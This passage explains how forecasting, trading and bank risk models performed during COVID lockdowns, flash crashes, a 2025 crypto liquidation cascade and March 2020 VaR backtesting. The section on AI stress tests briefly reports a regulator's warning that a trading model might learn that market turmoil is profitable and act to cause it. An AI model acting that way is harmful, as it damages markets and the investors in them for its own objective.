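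August was also early to judge some of these models. Banks' market-risk models could fail visibly within days in March 2020, but errors in a loan-default model show up only when borrowers miss payments. Payment holidays postponed that, so a bank that reported no problem may not yet have been able to detect one.

Half the banks in the survey said machine learning and data science had become more important to their future operations, and none said they had become less important. So although New America says the pandemic led to an expected slowdown in banks' AI investment, the survey doesn't suggest that banks lost confidence in the technology.

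### Correcting the French electricity forecast

The clearest measurements of adaptation come from France, where lockdown cut electricity use by about 10% and made weekday use resemble Saturday use. In *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020) tested several corrections to a generalized additive model, the type that EDF, the main French electricity provider, relies on. This type of model adds up separate curves for influences such as temperature and the time of year. The researchers trained a separate version for each half hour of the day, using data from 2012 to August 2019.

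A few days of lockdown data are far too little to re-estimate all those curves. The team therefore kept each curve's shape and multiplied it by a factor that could change over time, which left about ten numbers to learn for each half hour. It updated them with a Kalman filter, which adjusts an estimate after every new observation and tracks the estimate's uncertainty.

With a single factor θ, the filter works like this:

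1. Multiply the old model's output f by θ to get the forecast.
2. When actual demand y arrives, calculate the error, e = y − θf.
3. Correct the factor by a share k of the error: new θ = θ + k × e / f.
4. Update the uncertainty: new u² = (1 − k) × u² + q.

Here u is the uncertainty in the forecast that comes from not knowing θ exactly, and q allows for the possibility that the true factor has changed since the last observation. The share is

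k = u² / (u² + s²),

where s is the usual size of random errors. If the factor is very uncertain, the filter attributes most of an error to the factor. If the factor is well established, the filter treats most of the error as chance.

Suppose the old model's output is 60 GW, θ is 1 and s is 0.6 GW. After years of stable data, u might be only 0.12 GW, which makes k about 4%. When lockdown cuts demand to 54 GW, the next forecast falls only to 59.8 GW. If the forecaster raises u to 6 GW on the day the lockdown begins, k is 99% and the next forecast is 54.1 GW. Obst and colleagues made such a one-time increase, which they call a break, on 16 March 2020. They knew the date from the news, so the filter didn't have to detect the change.

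The table gives the average percentage errors. The slow filter sets q to zero, so k keeps shrinking as data accumulate. The continuous filter keeps q above zero, which lets the factors keep changing.

| Method | Before lockdown | 16 March to 15 April | 16 April to 7 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, no correction | 1.39% | 4.83% | 3.12% |
| Slow filter | 1.38% | 4.81% | 2.85% |
| Slow filter with a break | – | 2.79% | 1.59% |
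| Continuous filter | 1.26% | 3.66% | 1.89% |
| Continuous filter with a break | – | 2.73% | 1.62% |
| Every day treated as a Saturday | 8.33% | 6.09% | 8.40% |
| Weighted mix of all methods | 1.28% | 2.54% | 1.49% |

The filters with a break cut the first month's error by more than 40%, and from mid-April their errors were close to pre-pandemic levels. Obst and colleagues used actual temperatures instead of weather forecasts, so every method's errors would have been somewhat higher in daily operation.

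Treating every day as a Saturday gave poor forecasts by itself, but removing this method from the combined forecast raised the first month's error from 2.54% to 3.01%. The other methods tended to forecast too much demand and the Saturday method too little, so their errors partly canceled out.

Forecasts recovered quickly in New York as well as in France. An analysis from the International Association for Energy Economics (IAEE) found that the New York grid operator's forecast errors rose in the first weeks of lockdown and had fallen by the third week.

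### One week of warning from Italy

A Kalman filter can't correct for a change until the first unusual day is over. Italy locked down on 9 March, a week before French demand changed, so Obst and colleagues used it as an early example. They built a similar model for Italy from 2015 to 2019 data and adjusted its coefficients to Italian demand from 28 February onward. They then scaled the adjustments by the ratio of French to Italian consumption and added them to the French model. This resembles Uber's pooling of cities, except that all the experience came from one country.

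On 16 and 17 March, the root-mean-square error was 1,984 MW with the Italian adjustment, 2,674 MW with the best Kalman filter and 3,005 MW with the old model. But Italian demand recovered sooner than French demand, and from mid-April the model that relied only on Italian adjustments had an error of 6.09%, about twice that of the uncorrected model. French data were plentiful by then, and a version that started from the Italian adjustments and kept learning from French data had an error of 1.72% over the same period.

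### When the lockdowns came back

The data in this test end on 7 June 2020, so the results don't show how the filters would have handled France's second lockdown that autumn. Demand changed much less the second time. R-bloggers' *Comparing 1st and 2nd lockdown using electricity consumption in France* (2020) reports that consumption fell 20% at large companies in the first lockdown and 6% in the second, and 27% and 18% at small and medium-sized companies. Electricity Forum's *Power Demand Seen Holding Firm In Europe’s Latest Lockdown* reports that total demand in France, Germany and the UK was close to normal for the season early in the second round of lockdowns.

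A model that had learned the drop in demand from the first lockdown would therefore have forecast too little demand in the second. For a large company that normally uses 100 units, subtracting spring's 20% drop gives a forecast of 80, but demand in the autumn was 94. Ignoring the lockdown would have given a forecast of 100, which is closer.

Melbourne had two long lockdowns in 2020. *Navigating Out-of-Distribution Electricity Load Forecasting during COVID-19* (Prabowo, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared fixed models with models that learned from every new hour of data, testing both on 13 groups of buildings in the city. The fixed models did badly in lockdown, but the updated models were more accurate during the lockdowns than before them, perhaps because emptier buildings use power more evenly.

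The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of updating. Every model began with only three months of training data, and for ten of the 13 groups those months were January to March. The fixed models were never trained on a Melbourne winter, so the lockdown can't explain all of their errors. The updated models had also been learning for longer by the time the lockdowns began.

A forecasting contest is a better test of what happens later. *State-Space Models Win the IEEE DataPort Competition* (de Vilmarest and Goude, 2021) describes the winning forecasts for an undisclosed place with average electricity demand of 1,100 MW. Contestants had to forecast each day's demand from data up to 8 a.m. the day before, and the organizers scored the forecasts for 18 January to 16 February 2021. The table gives the average error in MW for four kinds of model trained on data up to January 2020. All versions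 include a small correction based on recent errors.

| Adaptation | Past demand only | Linear | Additive curves | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.6 | 22.8 | 22.7 | 16.7 |
| Slow filter | 20.5 | 15.7 | 17.0 | 22.9 |
| Slow filter with a break in March 2020 | 27.9 | 14.4 | 28.4 | 35.4 |
| Continuous filter | 14.4 | 14.9 | 15.3 | 13.0 |
| Continuous filter with a break in March 2020 | 16.2 | 13.6 | 14.3 | 12.3 |
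| Faster continuous filter | 14.3 | 11.2 | 12.4 | 12.4 |

The slow filter with a break had the lowest error of any single method in the French test from mid-April to June 2020. In the contest, it was the worst option for three of the four models, worse even than no adaptation. The break had made the filter discard most of the information from before March 2020. After that, the filter gave data from the lockdown spring as much weight as data from the most recent week, and by January it had little cold-weather data to use.

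The main danger of fast adaptation is that new data erase useful older knowledge, which computer scientists call catastrophic forgetting. A break is safer if the model keeps adapting afterwards, as the continuous filters did. But constant adaptation makes forecasts worse in quiet periods, because a filter that adapts quickly also follows random errors. De Vilmarest and Goude note that the faster filter was the best option for most models in the contest but not on earlier data.

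They also tested a filter called VIKING, which estimates from the data how fast it should adapt, so it needs no manual signal that a lockdown has begun. Its errors were 11.5 MW for the linear model and 12.7 MW for the additive one, almost as low as the faster filter's. *Human spatial dynamics for electricity demand forecasting (2023)* later applied VIKING to French demand during the 2022 energy crisis.

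The team's own interventions were less successful. During the contest, the team kept changing its combination of models in response to the latest results and finished with an error of 10.84 MW. If it had kept its first combination, the error would have been 10.51 MW. PJM's staff made a similar mistake before Christmas 2022, when they lowered a forecast because of a few hours of low demand.

### Keeping, removing or flagging the data from 2020

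When ordinary life returns, the simplest option is to delete the lockdown from the training data. Forecasters who delete all of 2020 also lose the last Christmas to fall on a Friday before 2026. Deleting only the lockdown can leave some of its effects in the data. Cai found that removing holidays from DoorDash's training data made almost no difference, probably because the holiday orders were still among the inputs for the following weeks. In the same way, lockdown data remains among the inputs for the first weeks after a lockdown.

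Pre-pandemic data also remained useful. *Hierarchical transfer learning with applications for electricity load forecasting (2021)* followed the French model until September 2020. Without correction, the model's root-mean-square error was 1,030 MW before the lockdown, 2,838 MW during it and 1,045 MW from 12 May to 17 September, so most of the old relations between weather, calendar and demand evidently still held.

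The team therefore kept the old model and trained a second one to predict its errors. The second model was a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and the team retrained it every day on pandemic data. Its inputs included an index of how strict the government's measures were and Google's figures on visits to places such as shops and offices. The correction cut the average error from 4.82% to 2.41% during the lockdown and from 1.84% to 1.03% afterwards. Combining forecasts from the 12 mainland regions reduced the lockdown error further, to 2.08%.

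Such inputs flag unusual data. With a lockdown column, a model can still learn the effects of temperature and weekdays from spring 2020 data, and attribute the unusual part of demand to the lockdown. An index of strictness is better than a yes-or-no column because it can distinguish a mild lockdown from a severe one, but it can't capture everything that changed between spring and autumn, such as how many companies had learned to stay open.

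Replacing the lockdown values with estimates of normal demand, as DoorDash later did for holidays, would keep them from distorting forecasts for the following weeks. This works less well for a two-month lockdown, because nobody knows what normal demand would have been over such a long period.

There is little direct evidence for choosing among these options. Keeping all the data worked best in Cai's comparison, but that was in the summer of 2020, when the pandemic was ongoing and its data still resembled the days to be forecast. For a model in use today, flagging the pandemic data seems the safest default. A team can check this with little effort by training one version with the flagged data and another without, then comparing them on a recent ordinary year. That test can't show which version would do better in another lockdown, but only the first was trained on any lockdown days.

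## Trading algorithms in flash crashes

A flash crash is a steep fall in market prices that mostly reverses within minutes. Unlike a holiday or a cold spell, it is partly caused by the programs responding to it. A trading program that sells because prices are falling makes them fall further.

Suppose ten firms each run a program that sells once the price has fallen by a set amount, and each program's sales push the price down by another percentage point. If the triggers are 2%, 3% and so on up to 11%, bad news that takes 2% off the price sets off the first program. Its sales take the fall to 3%, which sets off the second, and so on until the price is down 12%. If the triggers are instead 2%, 4%, 6% and so on, the same news sets off only the first program and the fall stops at 3%.

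A firm can't tell from its own program which of these markets it is in. Past prices don't help much either if other firms have since changed their triggers. Even a hundred past flash crashes would show only what earlier mixes of programs did, so they wouldn't predict the next crash as well as a hundred past Thanksgivings would predict the next Thanksgiving.

### 6 May 2010, minute by minute

The best-documented flash crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index. Each contract was worth about $50,000 and traded only on the electronic system of the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) published a joint reconstruction of the crash in September 2010. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) quotes it at length.

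| New York time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | A mutual fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:32 to 2:45 | The program sells about 35,000 contracts. Some buyers sell shares and index funds at the same time, which carries the fall into the stock market |
| 2:41 to 2:45 | The broad market falls another 5% to 6% |
| 2:45:28 | Buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remain, under 1% of the level that morning. CME's system pauses trading for five seconds |
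| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the E-mini steadies and then recovers |
| 2:46 to 2:50 | Shares in the consulting firm Accenture fall from $39.98 to one cent and return to $39.51 |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is almost back to its earlier level |

The selling program was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price or time. On the three days before the crash, traders exchanged about 99 contracts a second. At that pace, the program would have sold about 530 contracts a minute and taken more than two hours to finish. It actually sold about 2,600 a minute. If it kept to its target, total trading must have been about 29,000 contracts a minute, five times the earlier pace.

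Much of that volume came from high-frequency traders passing contracts to one another. According to the official report, they traded more than 27,000 contracts in the 14 seconds before the pause, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. These trades still counted toward the volume that set the program's pace.

A simplified calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Let V be the other trading per minute, s the program's sales per minute, and r the number of times fast traders resell each of those contracts. The program then sells

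s = 0.09 × (V + s + r × s), so s = 0.09 × V / (1 − 0.09 × (1 + r)).

If V is 6,000, the program sells about 590 contracts a minute when nobody resells them and about 1,170 when r is 5. When r is 10, it sells 54,000 a minute, far more than the market could absorb. The calculation leaves out the one-minute delay and all the other sellers, but it shows how a rule that is cautious in a normal market can become dangerous because of how other programs respond.

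By 2:45 there were hardly any buyers left. Duffy (2010), then CME's chairman, told the US Senate that sales of 1,100 contracts moved the E-mini by 12.75 points, more than 1%, in about half a second. In the previous days, the market had traded that many contracts every 11 seconds.

That drop triggered CME's automatic pause, which prevents a chain of stop orders (instructions to sell once the price falls to a given level) from moving the price too far. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but the system did not execute any. It then set a new starting price by auction, as it does every morning. CME Group (2010) credits the pause with bringing buyers back. The exchange was praising its own safeguard, but the timing supports its claim. According to the official report, the selling program kept selling for several minutes after trading resumed, while prices rose.

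The pause applied only to futures. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds were executed at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level. For some sell orders, the only bids available were stub quotes, placeholders as low as a cent that dealers never expected to honor. CME asked regulators to abolish stub quotes.

### What the fastest traders did

Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every E-mini trade on 6 May and the three days before it, including the account on each side. They picked out accounts that bought and sold all day while holding only small positions. They labeled the 16 most active ones high-frequency traders and the rest, nearly 200, market makers.

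Neither the high-frequency traders nor the market makers could have absorbed the big order. The high-frequency traders together never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and the market makers never held more than 1,500. In the minutes before the pause, long-term sellers sold about 30,000 more contracts than long-term buyers bought.

The researchers then checked whether the groups behaved differently in the crash. For each second, they related the change in a group's holdings to current and recent price changes, and tested whether this relation shifted while prices were falling. It shifted for the market makers, but the researchers found no significant overall change for the high-frequency traders. Those 16 accounts behaved much the same on 6 May as they had on 3, 4 and 5 May.

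Some of that ordinary behavior could speed up a fall. On the three earlier days, high-frequency traders made 34% of sales that filled a waiting buy order at the best price, but 55% of the last such sales before the price dropped. Such selling hardly matters when thousands of buy orders are waiting at slightly lower prices, but shortly before the pause on 6 May, the same traders quickly sold about 2,000 contracts, roughly twice the number of buy orders left at the bottom.

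These records omit orders that never led to a trade, so the study could not detect whether the fast traders withdrew their buy orders as the price fell. The falling phase also lasted only 13 minutes, so a modest change in behavior might not have reached statistical significance. Still, the result makes it unlikely that the fast programs malfunctioned or switched to a special crash mode.

The cause of the crash is still in dispute. Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that the official account left many in the industry unconvinced. News reports named the seller as the asset manager Waddell & Reed. According to CNNMoney (2010), the company replied that perhaps 250 others had traded the contract that day and that it had not meant to disrupt the market. In *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) concluded that "there was no one culprit" and pointed to a market where traders were already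 nervous about Europe and buyers were scarce.

Kirilenko and colleagues list several rival findings. The data firm Nanex argued that the big seller only posted offers and waited for buyers, which would make it a less likely cause of the crash. Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of its orders were market orders, which trade immediately, and suspect that the usual link between futures and index funds broke down. Easley and colleagues found abnormal order patterns hours before the crash. In 2015 US prosecutors charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, who later admitted to placing large orders he intended to cancel.

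These explanations can all be partly true, and a single crash is not enough to measure how much each one contributed. Each also implies a different safeguard. A price limit on the selling program would have helped if its order was the main cause, but not if the market was about to fail anyway.

### The pauses of 24 August 2015

The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* lists recommendations that an advisory committee made in February 2011; the official report of 2010 contained none. US exchanges then introduced trading pauses for individual shares and funds under a system known as limit up-limit down. The system sets a band around each security's recent average price, usually 5% either way for large securities and 10% in the first 15 minutes of the day. If the best bid or offer stays at the edge of the band for more than 15 seconds, trading stops for at least five minutes.

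The first big test came on Monday, 24 August 2015, after worries about China's economy had sent markets down worldwide. The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* reports 1,278 halts in 327 exchange-traded products, an average of about four each. Most of these products are exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which hold a basket of shares and trade like a single share. According to The Trade, the SEC found that opening procedures and trading rules had worsened the volatility.

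The pauses kept trades inside the bands, which prevented sales at one cent. But the rules can delay a recovery. The first band of the day is centered on the opening price, even if that price is wrong. Suppose a fund holds shares worth $100 but opens at $80 because few buyers have arrived. The 10% band runs from $72 to $88. Buyers who try to bring the price back to $100 reach the upper edge at $88, and trading stops for five minutes. During the pause, traders who would normally buy the underpriced fund and sell the shares it holds can't do so, and they may stay away from similar funds too.

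In *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, SEC economists Gerig and Murphy (2016) examined which funds paused by comparing 926 ETFs with their own records from the four previous Mondays. Trading volume in the first hour averaged 7.5 times the normal level. The quarter of funds with the largest jumps in volume were seven times as likely to pause as the quarter with the smallest. The quarter that lost the most waiting orders were five times as likely to pause as the quarter that lost the fewest.

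A fund's size, usual dollar trading volume, volatility and usual order-book depth did not predict whether trading in it would pause, so choosing funds that were easy to trade in July would have given little protection in August. The best predictor was how closely a fund tracked the S&P 500. The quarter of funds that tracked it most closely were 21 times as likely to have a trading pause as the quarter that tracked it least closely, perhaps because investors in a hurry to leave the whole market sell those funds first.

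Gerig and Murphy also report that four factors perfectly separated 20 very similar funds into those that paused and those that didn't. The factors are better for explaining the morning than for predicting it, because one of them is the volume over the whole first hour, and most of the funds that paused did so within the first 15 minutes.

### The cryptocurrency crash of 10 October 2025

Cryptocurrency exchanges operate around the clock and lack the automatic trading halts of stock markets. FTI Consulting's *The Crypto Crash of October 2025* (2025) reports that after a threat of 100% US tariffs on China, exchanges force-closed more than $19 billion of positions in about a day. The exchanges' own programs deepened the crash. It fits the definition of a flash crash only loosely, because it began a decline that continued into December.

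Most of the trading was in perpetual futures, contracts without an end date that let people bet with borrowed money. With $1,000 of collateral, a trader might hold a position worth $10,000. *Autodeleveraging* (2025) explains that a price fall of about 10% then wipes out the collateral. The exchange's software sells the position before that happens, which lowers the price and can trigger the sale of another trader's position.

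If each dollar of forced sales causes n dollars of further forced sales, the total is

first sales / (1 − n).

If each dollar of forced liquidation triggers another n dollars on average, an initial $1 billion grows to a total of $2 billion when n is 0.5 and $10 billion when n is 0.9. When n is 1 or more, the chain doesn't stop by itself. *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* (2026) describes the October 2025 cascade as subcritical, meaning that n was below 1. Its detailed trading data begin in May 2025, so October was the only crash in which it could measure the chain directly.

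When forced sales no longer cover the losses and its insurance fund runs out, an exchange turns to its last safeguard, auto-deleveraging. It closes profitable positions on the other side and uses part of the gains to cover the losses. *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (2026) reports that large exchanges including Binance and Hyperliquid used it widely that night. On Hyperliquid, most of it happened within minutes. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) counts about $2.05 billion of positions closed this way during the day, with one burst in the five minutes after 21:16 UTC.

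The safeguard covered Hyperliquid's losses but took more money than it needed to. *Slippage-at-Risk (SaR)* (2026) reports that traders owed $304.5 million they couldn't pay, and that the exchange took $704.6 million from profitable accounts. That is 2.3 times the amount needed. The paper gives the ratio as eight, which doesn't match its own figures.

Cryptonewz (2026) reports that some of those profitable accounts belonged to market makers. Auto-deleveraging protects the exchange, but it partly does so by harming these firms, which other traders need most in a crash. For example, a market maker might hold $1 million in coins and an equal bet against them in futures, so that a price change has no net effect. If the price falls by 20%, the coins lose $200,000 and the futures position gains the same amount. If the exchange then closes the futures position, the market maker has $800,000 in coins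 and no protection against further falls. The safe response is to sell the coins or stop trading, and both make the crash worse for everyone else.

*Slippage-at-Risk* argues that the crash was predictable because order books were visibly thin. A thin order book shows that a market is fragile, but not when a shock will come. *Where does the criticality live?* (2026) looked for early warnings of seven crypto crashes since 2022. One possible sign is that each price change starts to resemble the one before it, as if the market were recovering more slowly from small disturbances. It appeared before the first four crashes, failed in February 2025, appeared again in April and was absent before the record crash in October.

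A team that had adopted this signal after four successes would have missed the next crash. By the formula for clean records, a signal that has worked four times in a row could still fail up to 53% of the time.

Stock markets also fell sharply in 2026, though over hours or days. The Jerusalem Post's *Drama in Seoul* reports that South Korea halted trading twice in June during a sell-off in AI and technology shares. In early November, US share prices plunged. Individual investors had been selling, but they bought more than $100 million of shares in the last ten minutes of trading, according to International Business Times' *Retail Investors Dumped Stocks As Wall Street Crashed* (2026). A model of investor behavior trained on the rest of that day would have predicted selling in those ten minutes.

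### Testing at twice the six-month peak

European law requires trading firms to prepare for such days. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) makes every firm that trades by algorithm run a stress test once a year, away from its live systems. Article 10 sets two minimum levels:

- twice the highest number of messages (orders, changes and cancellations) that the firm sent and received in the previous six months
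- twice the highest trading volume that it reached in those six months

Doubling the busiest volume of the last half-year may fall well short of the volume in a crash. If a firm's own volume had risen as much as the average ETF's did on 24 August 2015, the firm would have had to handle 7.5 times its normal volume. Doubling reaches that level only if the busiest period was already 3.75 times normal. If a day that busy occurs once every five years on average, about 89% of half-years contain none.

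The standard also changes over time. Just after a crash, the doubled peak is very demanding. Six months later, the crash drops out of the window and the required level falls, although the next crash is no less likely. Exchanges face a stricter rule, with tests that start from the highest number of messages in the previous five years, according to the text published by Better Regulation. With the same return period, about a third of five-year windows would still contain no crash.

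A longer window would be easy to adopt, but it would not fix the main weakness of a volume test, which checks only whether an algorithm can handle high volume. The selling program of May 2010 would have passed because it handled five times the normal volume without technical trouble, even though the danger lay in how it responded to that volume.

Article 5 requires firms to test that an algorithm does not contribute to disorderly trading and keeps working in stressed markets, but it doesn't define a stressed market. Article 8 requires firms to set limits on prices, order values and positions before they start using an algorithm. Article 12 requires a switch that cancels all of a firm's open orders at once.

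Limits and switches are fallbacks that don't require a forecast of the next crash. A rule to stop selling once the price fell 3% below its starting level would have halted the 2010 program early. The drawback is that when many firms choose similar limits, their programs stop buying at the same moment. The regulation has each firm test its own systems, and those tests can't detect this problem.

### Simulated markets

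The simplest way to test a trading algorithm is to replay the orders of a past day and let the algorithm trade against them. This works only for small orders, because the recorded traders can't react to what the algorithm does. If the 2010 program had sold 75,000 contracts in a replay of 5 May, the fast traders in the recording would not have passed its contracts around, and the buyers would not have left the market.

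A simulated market replaces the recording with artificial traders. Each follows a rule, such as buying when its holdings are low or selling when prices fall, and a copy of the exchange's software matches their orders. The tester can then add a large seller, remove half the market makers or make the fast traders faster, and run the same afternoon thousands of times. Hayes and colleagues built such a model of the E-mini in 2012 to study the flash crash. Kirilenko and colleagues cite its simulated trading as support for their own way of sorting accounts into groups.

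Thousands of simulated runs are not thousands of independent examples, because they all depend on the rules the designer gave the artificial traders. The data for checking those rules in a crash come from a few afternoons. A designer could probably reproduce the price curve of 6 May with a careless seller, a broken link between futures and funds, or a trader who cancels fake orders. The three models would fit equally well but imply different safeguards. Simulations are therefore more useful for finding ways an algorithm can fail than for estimating how often it will.

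Firms also don't know their competitors' programs, which makes a crash harder to simulate. In the example of the ten firms, a simulation that set the triggers one point too far apart would predict a fall of 3% instead of 12%.

### Stress tests for AI

Regulators can see more of the market than any single firm. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms using similar AI models could take similar positions and sell together in a crisis. It also said that a trading model might learn that turmoil is profitable and act to cause it. In January 2026 the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee called on the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority to run stress tests for AI-driven market shocks.

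In a test of this kind that ended in 2024, the Bank asked about 50 banks, insurers, funds and other firms how they would respond to the same severe market shock, and worked out the combined effect. Checking a single bank's loss estimates would not show how one firm's sales lower prices for other firms.

The same method would be hard to apply to a flash crash. The shock in the Bank's exercise developed over days, and people could describe what they would do. A trading program acts within milliseconds, and if it learned its strategy from data, its owners may not be able to predict how it would respond to prices unlike any in that data. The regulator would therefore have to run the firms' programs together in a simulated market. Firms would be reluctant to hand over these programs, which are their most valuable secrets, and the results would go out of date whenever a firm retrained its model.

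Publishing the scenario in advance would also lead firms to adjust their models to pass the test. Models tuned to the same imaginary crash may become more alike, which is the danger the test is meant to detect.

The regulator could avoid most of these difficulties with a more modest test, asking each firm how far prices must fall before its programs start selling, stop buying or shut down, and how large its positions usually are. Combining the answers would reveal a row of triggers like the one in the ten-firm example, and no firm would have to hand over its code. The test would work well for programs with fixed limits, but less well for a model that has no set trigger and computes each decision afresh.

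## Bank risk models, crises and the counting of bad days

A bank that trades bonds, shares and currencies has to hold capital, shareholders' money that can absorb losses. Supervisors let large banks calculate part of the required amount with their own models. Each evening the model estimates how much the bank could lose the next day, and the next day's result shows whether the loss exceeded that estimate. That gives about 250 comparisons a year, far more than DoorDash gets for Thanksgiving, but only a handful involve large losses.

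The estimate is value at risk, or VaR, the loss that the bank expects to exceed on only 1% of days. Banks often calculate it by historical simulation. The bank takes its current positions, works out what they would have gained or lost on each of the last 250 trading days, and sorts the results. One percent of 250 is 2.5, so VaR is roughly the third-largest loss. If the three largest losses are $14 million, $12 million and $10 million, VaR is about $10 million, and it would still be about $10 million if the largest loss were $50 million.

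Capital rules use a longer horizon. In *Market Risk Measurement. Preliminary Lessons from the COVID-19 Crisis*, Lazar and Zhang explain that a ten-day VaR of $1 million means a 99% chance of losing no more than that over ten trading days. Supervisors test the one-day version because ten-day periods give fewer separate results and the bank's positions change during them.

### Four exceptions or five

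An exception is a day on which the loss exceeds VaR. The Basel Committee, which writes international banking standards, defined three zones in its *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996). A bank with up to four exceptions in 250 days is in the green zone, one with five to nine is in the yellow zone and one with ten or more is in the red zone. The multiplier in the capital calculation is 3 in the green zone, rises from 3.4 to 3.85 across the yellow zone and is 4 in the red zone.

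An accurate model has 2.5 exceptions a year on average. If each day is independent of the others, the chance of exactly k exceptions is

P(k) = C(250, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(250 − k),

where C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250. Adding the results for 0 to 4 gives 89.2%, so an accurate model has five or more exceptions in about 11% of years. The same sum with other rates shows how many bad models pass.

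| True share of days with an exception | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (accurate) | 89.2% | 10.7% | 0.03% |
| 2% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 3% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

A model that produces twice the proper number of exceptions on average has a 44% chance of a green result. The Committee published these probabilities, concluded that no single cut-off would work, and added the yellow zone so that supervisors could ask for more information before deciding.

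A longer test would better distinguish accurate models from inaccurate ones. With 1,500 trading days and a cut-off of 22 exceptions, the chance of rejecting an accurate model and the chance of accepting a model with a 2% exception rate are both about 5%. But 1,500 trading days is six years, and by then the bank will have different positions and probably a different model.

The error may matter little in calm markets. If daily results follow a bell curve, a model with exceptions on 2% of days sets VaR about 12% too low. Large losses are more common than a bell curve implies, so the real shortfall can be bigger. Counting exceptions doesn't measure that shortfall. *Systemic US banks incurred 42 VAR breaches in Q1*, a report by the trade publication Risk.net, found that some losses in early 2020 were more than four times VaR. Each counted as one exception, as would a loss one dollar over VaR.

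### Exceptions that arrive together

The calculation above assumes that an exception today doesn't make one tomorrow more likely. In a crisis it does, because markets stay turbulent for weeks and historical simulation reacts slowly. A model could have no exceptions for nine years and 25 in the tenth, during a crisis. Its exception rate would average exactly 1% over the decade, and it would get nine green results in a row before failing in the crisis year.

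The textbook test for clustering compares how often exceptions follow another exception with how often they follow an ordinary day. Let L₁ be the probability of the observed sequence if the two rates differ, and L₀ its probability if they are the same. The test statistic is

LR = 2 × (log L₁ − log L₀),

and a value above 3.84 is evidence of clustering at the usual 5% level. Suppose a bank has six exceptions in 250 days. If two of them come the day after another exception, LR is 8.1 and the model fails. If only one does, LR is 2.4 and the model passes, so the result depends on a single day. The test also misses exceptions that come every other day.

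A looser test checks whether anything known in advance predicts exceptions. Nothing should if the model is accurate, because the model would already have used that information to raise VaR. Anderson and Mawhirter (2023), in *Evaluating Banks' Value-at-Risk Models during the COVID-19 Crisis*, report that exceptions at banks' trading desks were predictable from exceptions in the previous ten business days and from the VIX, an index of expected share-price volatility. Past exceptions became a better predictor during the crisis.

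### March 2020

Nine of the most important US banks had 57 exceptions in the first quarter of 2020, an average of 6.3 each, according to *Banks' Backtesting Exceptions during the COVID-19 Crash*, by the Federal Reserve economists Abboud, Anderson and colleagues (2021). An accurate model has only a 4% chance of six or more in a full year. Risk.net's count for a different group of banks ranges from none at BNY Mellon to eight at Wells Fargo. In France, BNP Paribas had nine, more than in the whole global financial crisis, according to *BNP incurs nine VAR breaches in Q1*.

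To find out whether the banks' models were at fault, Abboud and colleagues tested simple alternatives on an equal mix of US shares, Treasury bonds and corporate bonds. Some were GARCH models, which update their estimate of volatility every day:

next variance = c + α × (today's surprise)² + β × today's variance.

Variance is volatility squared. On 6 March, α was 0.29 and β was 0.59. Ignoring the small constant c, if a portfolio with a daily volatility of 1% lost 4% in a day, those values would raise its VaR from about 2.3% to 5.3% overnight. In a historical simulation, the same loss would be one of the 250 days in the sample.

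| Model | Exceptions, first quarter of 2020 |
|---|---|
| GARCH, re-estimated daily | 6 |
| GARCH with settings from 2019 | 9 |
| GARCH with settings from 2019 and data a week late | 11 |
| Historical simulation | 9 |
| Banks' own models on their own portfolios, average | 6.3 |

Abboud and colleagues conclude that extraordinary markets caused most of the exceptions, since the banks did about as well as the best benchmark even though their portfolios were much more complicated. They caution that banks tend to set VaR too high in normal times, because exceptions are costly, and that this cushion may have reduced the number of exceptions in March. Some exceptions also seem to have been avoidable, since both late data and outdated settings made GARCH perform worse in the table.

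Their evidence that markets had changed is mixed. The estimate of α rose to 0.39 by 28 March, but the standard errors are 0.07 and 0.11, so the rise alone is weak evidence. They also compare the worst day of early 2020, when the S&P 500 fell 12%, with the 1-in-100 day of 2007 to 2009, when it fell 6%. The index fell about 9% on the worst day of 2008, so the gap between the two crises is smaller than that comparison suggests, though 2020 was still worse.

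### Waiving the penalty

Without intervention, the exceptions would have raised US banks' capital requirements by $3.3 billion, or 9% of their total for market risk. US and European regulators prevented such increases within weeks, in different ways.

- **United States:** In March and April, supervisors let certain banks keep their multiplier from 31 December 2019, according to the OCC's *Market Risk* (2020), a bulletin from a federal bank regulator. They later struck every exception between 6 and 27 March from the count.
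- **Britain:** From 30 March, banks could offset the increase by cutting their capital for risks that VaR leaves out. The PRA's *Update to the temporary approach to VAR back-testing exceptions* (2020) ended this in September and told banks to apply for exclusions instead. The PRA is the Bank of England's supervisory arm.
- **Euro area:** On 16 April the ECB (2020) lowered a second multiplier, which supervisors set by judgment, to compensate for the rise in the first. In June the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2020/873* (2020) let supervisors exclude exceptions from 2020 and 2021 that did not result from faults in a model.

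The main argument for relief was that the penalty is procyclical, because banks must hold more capital just when they are losing money. VaR already rises with volatility, so a higher multiplier would have raised capital requirements a second time. Regulators feared that banks would respond by lending less and trading less with customers, which would have made the downturn worse. A speaker at an event organised by the derivatives trade association, ISDA (2020), said the exceptions "had nothing to do with deficiencies of the internal models".

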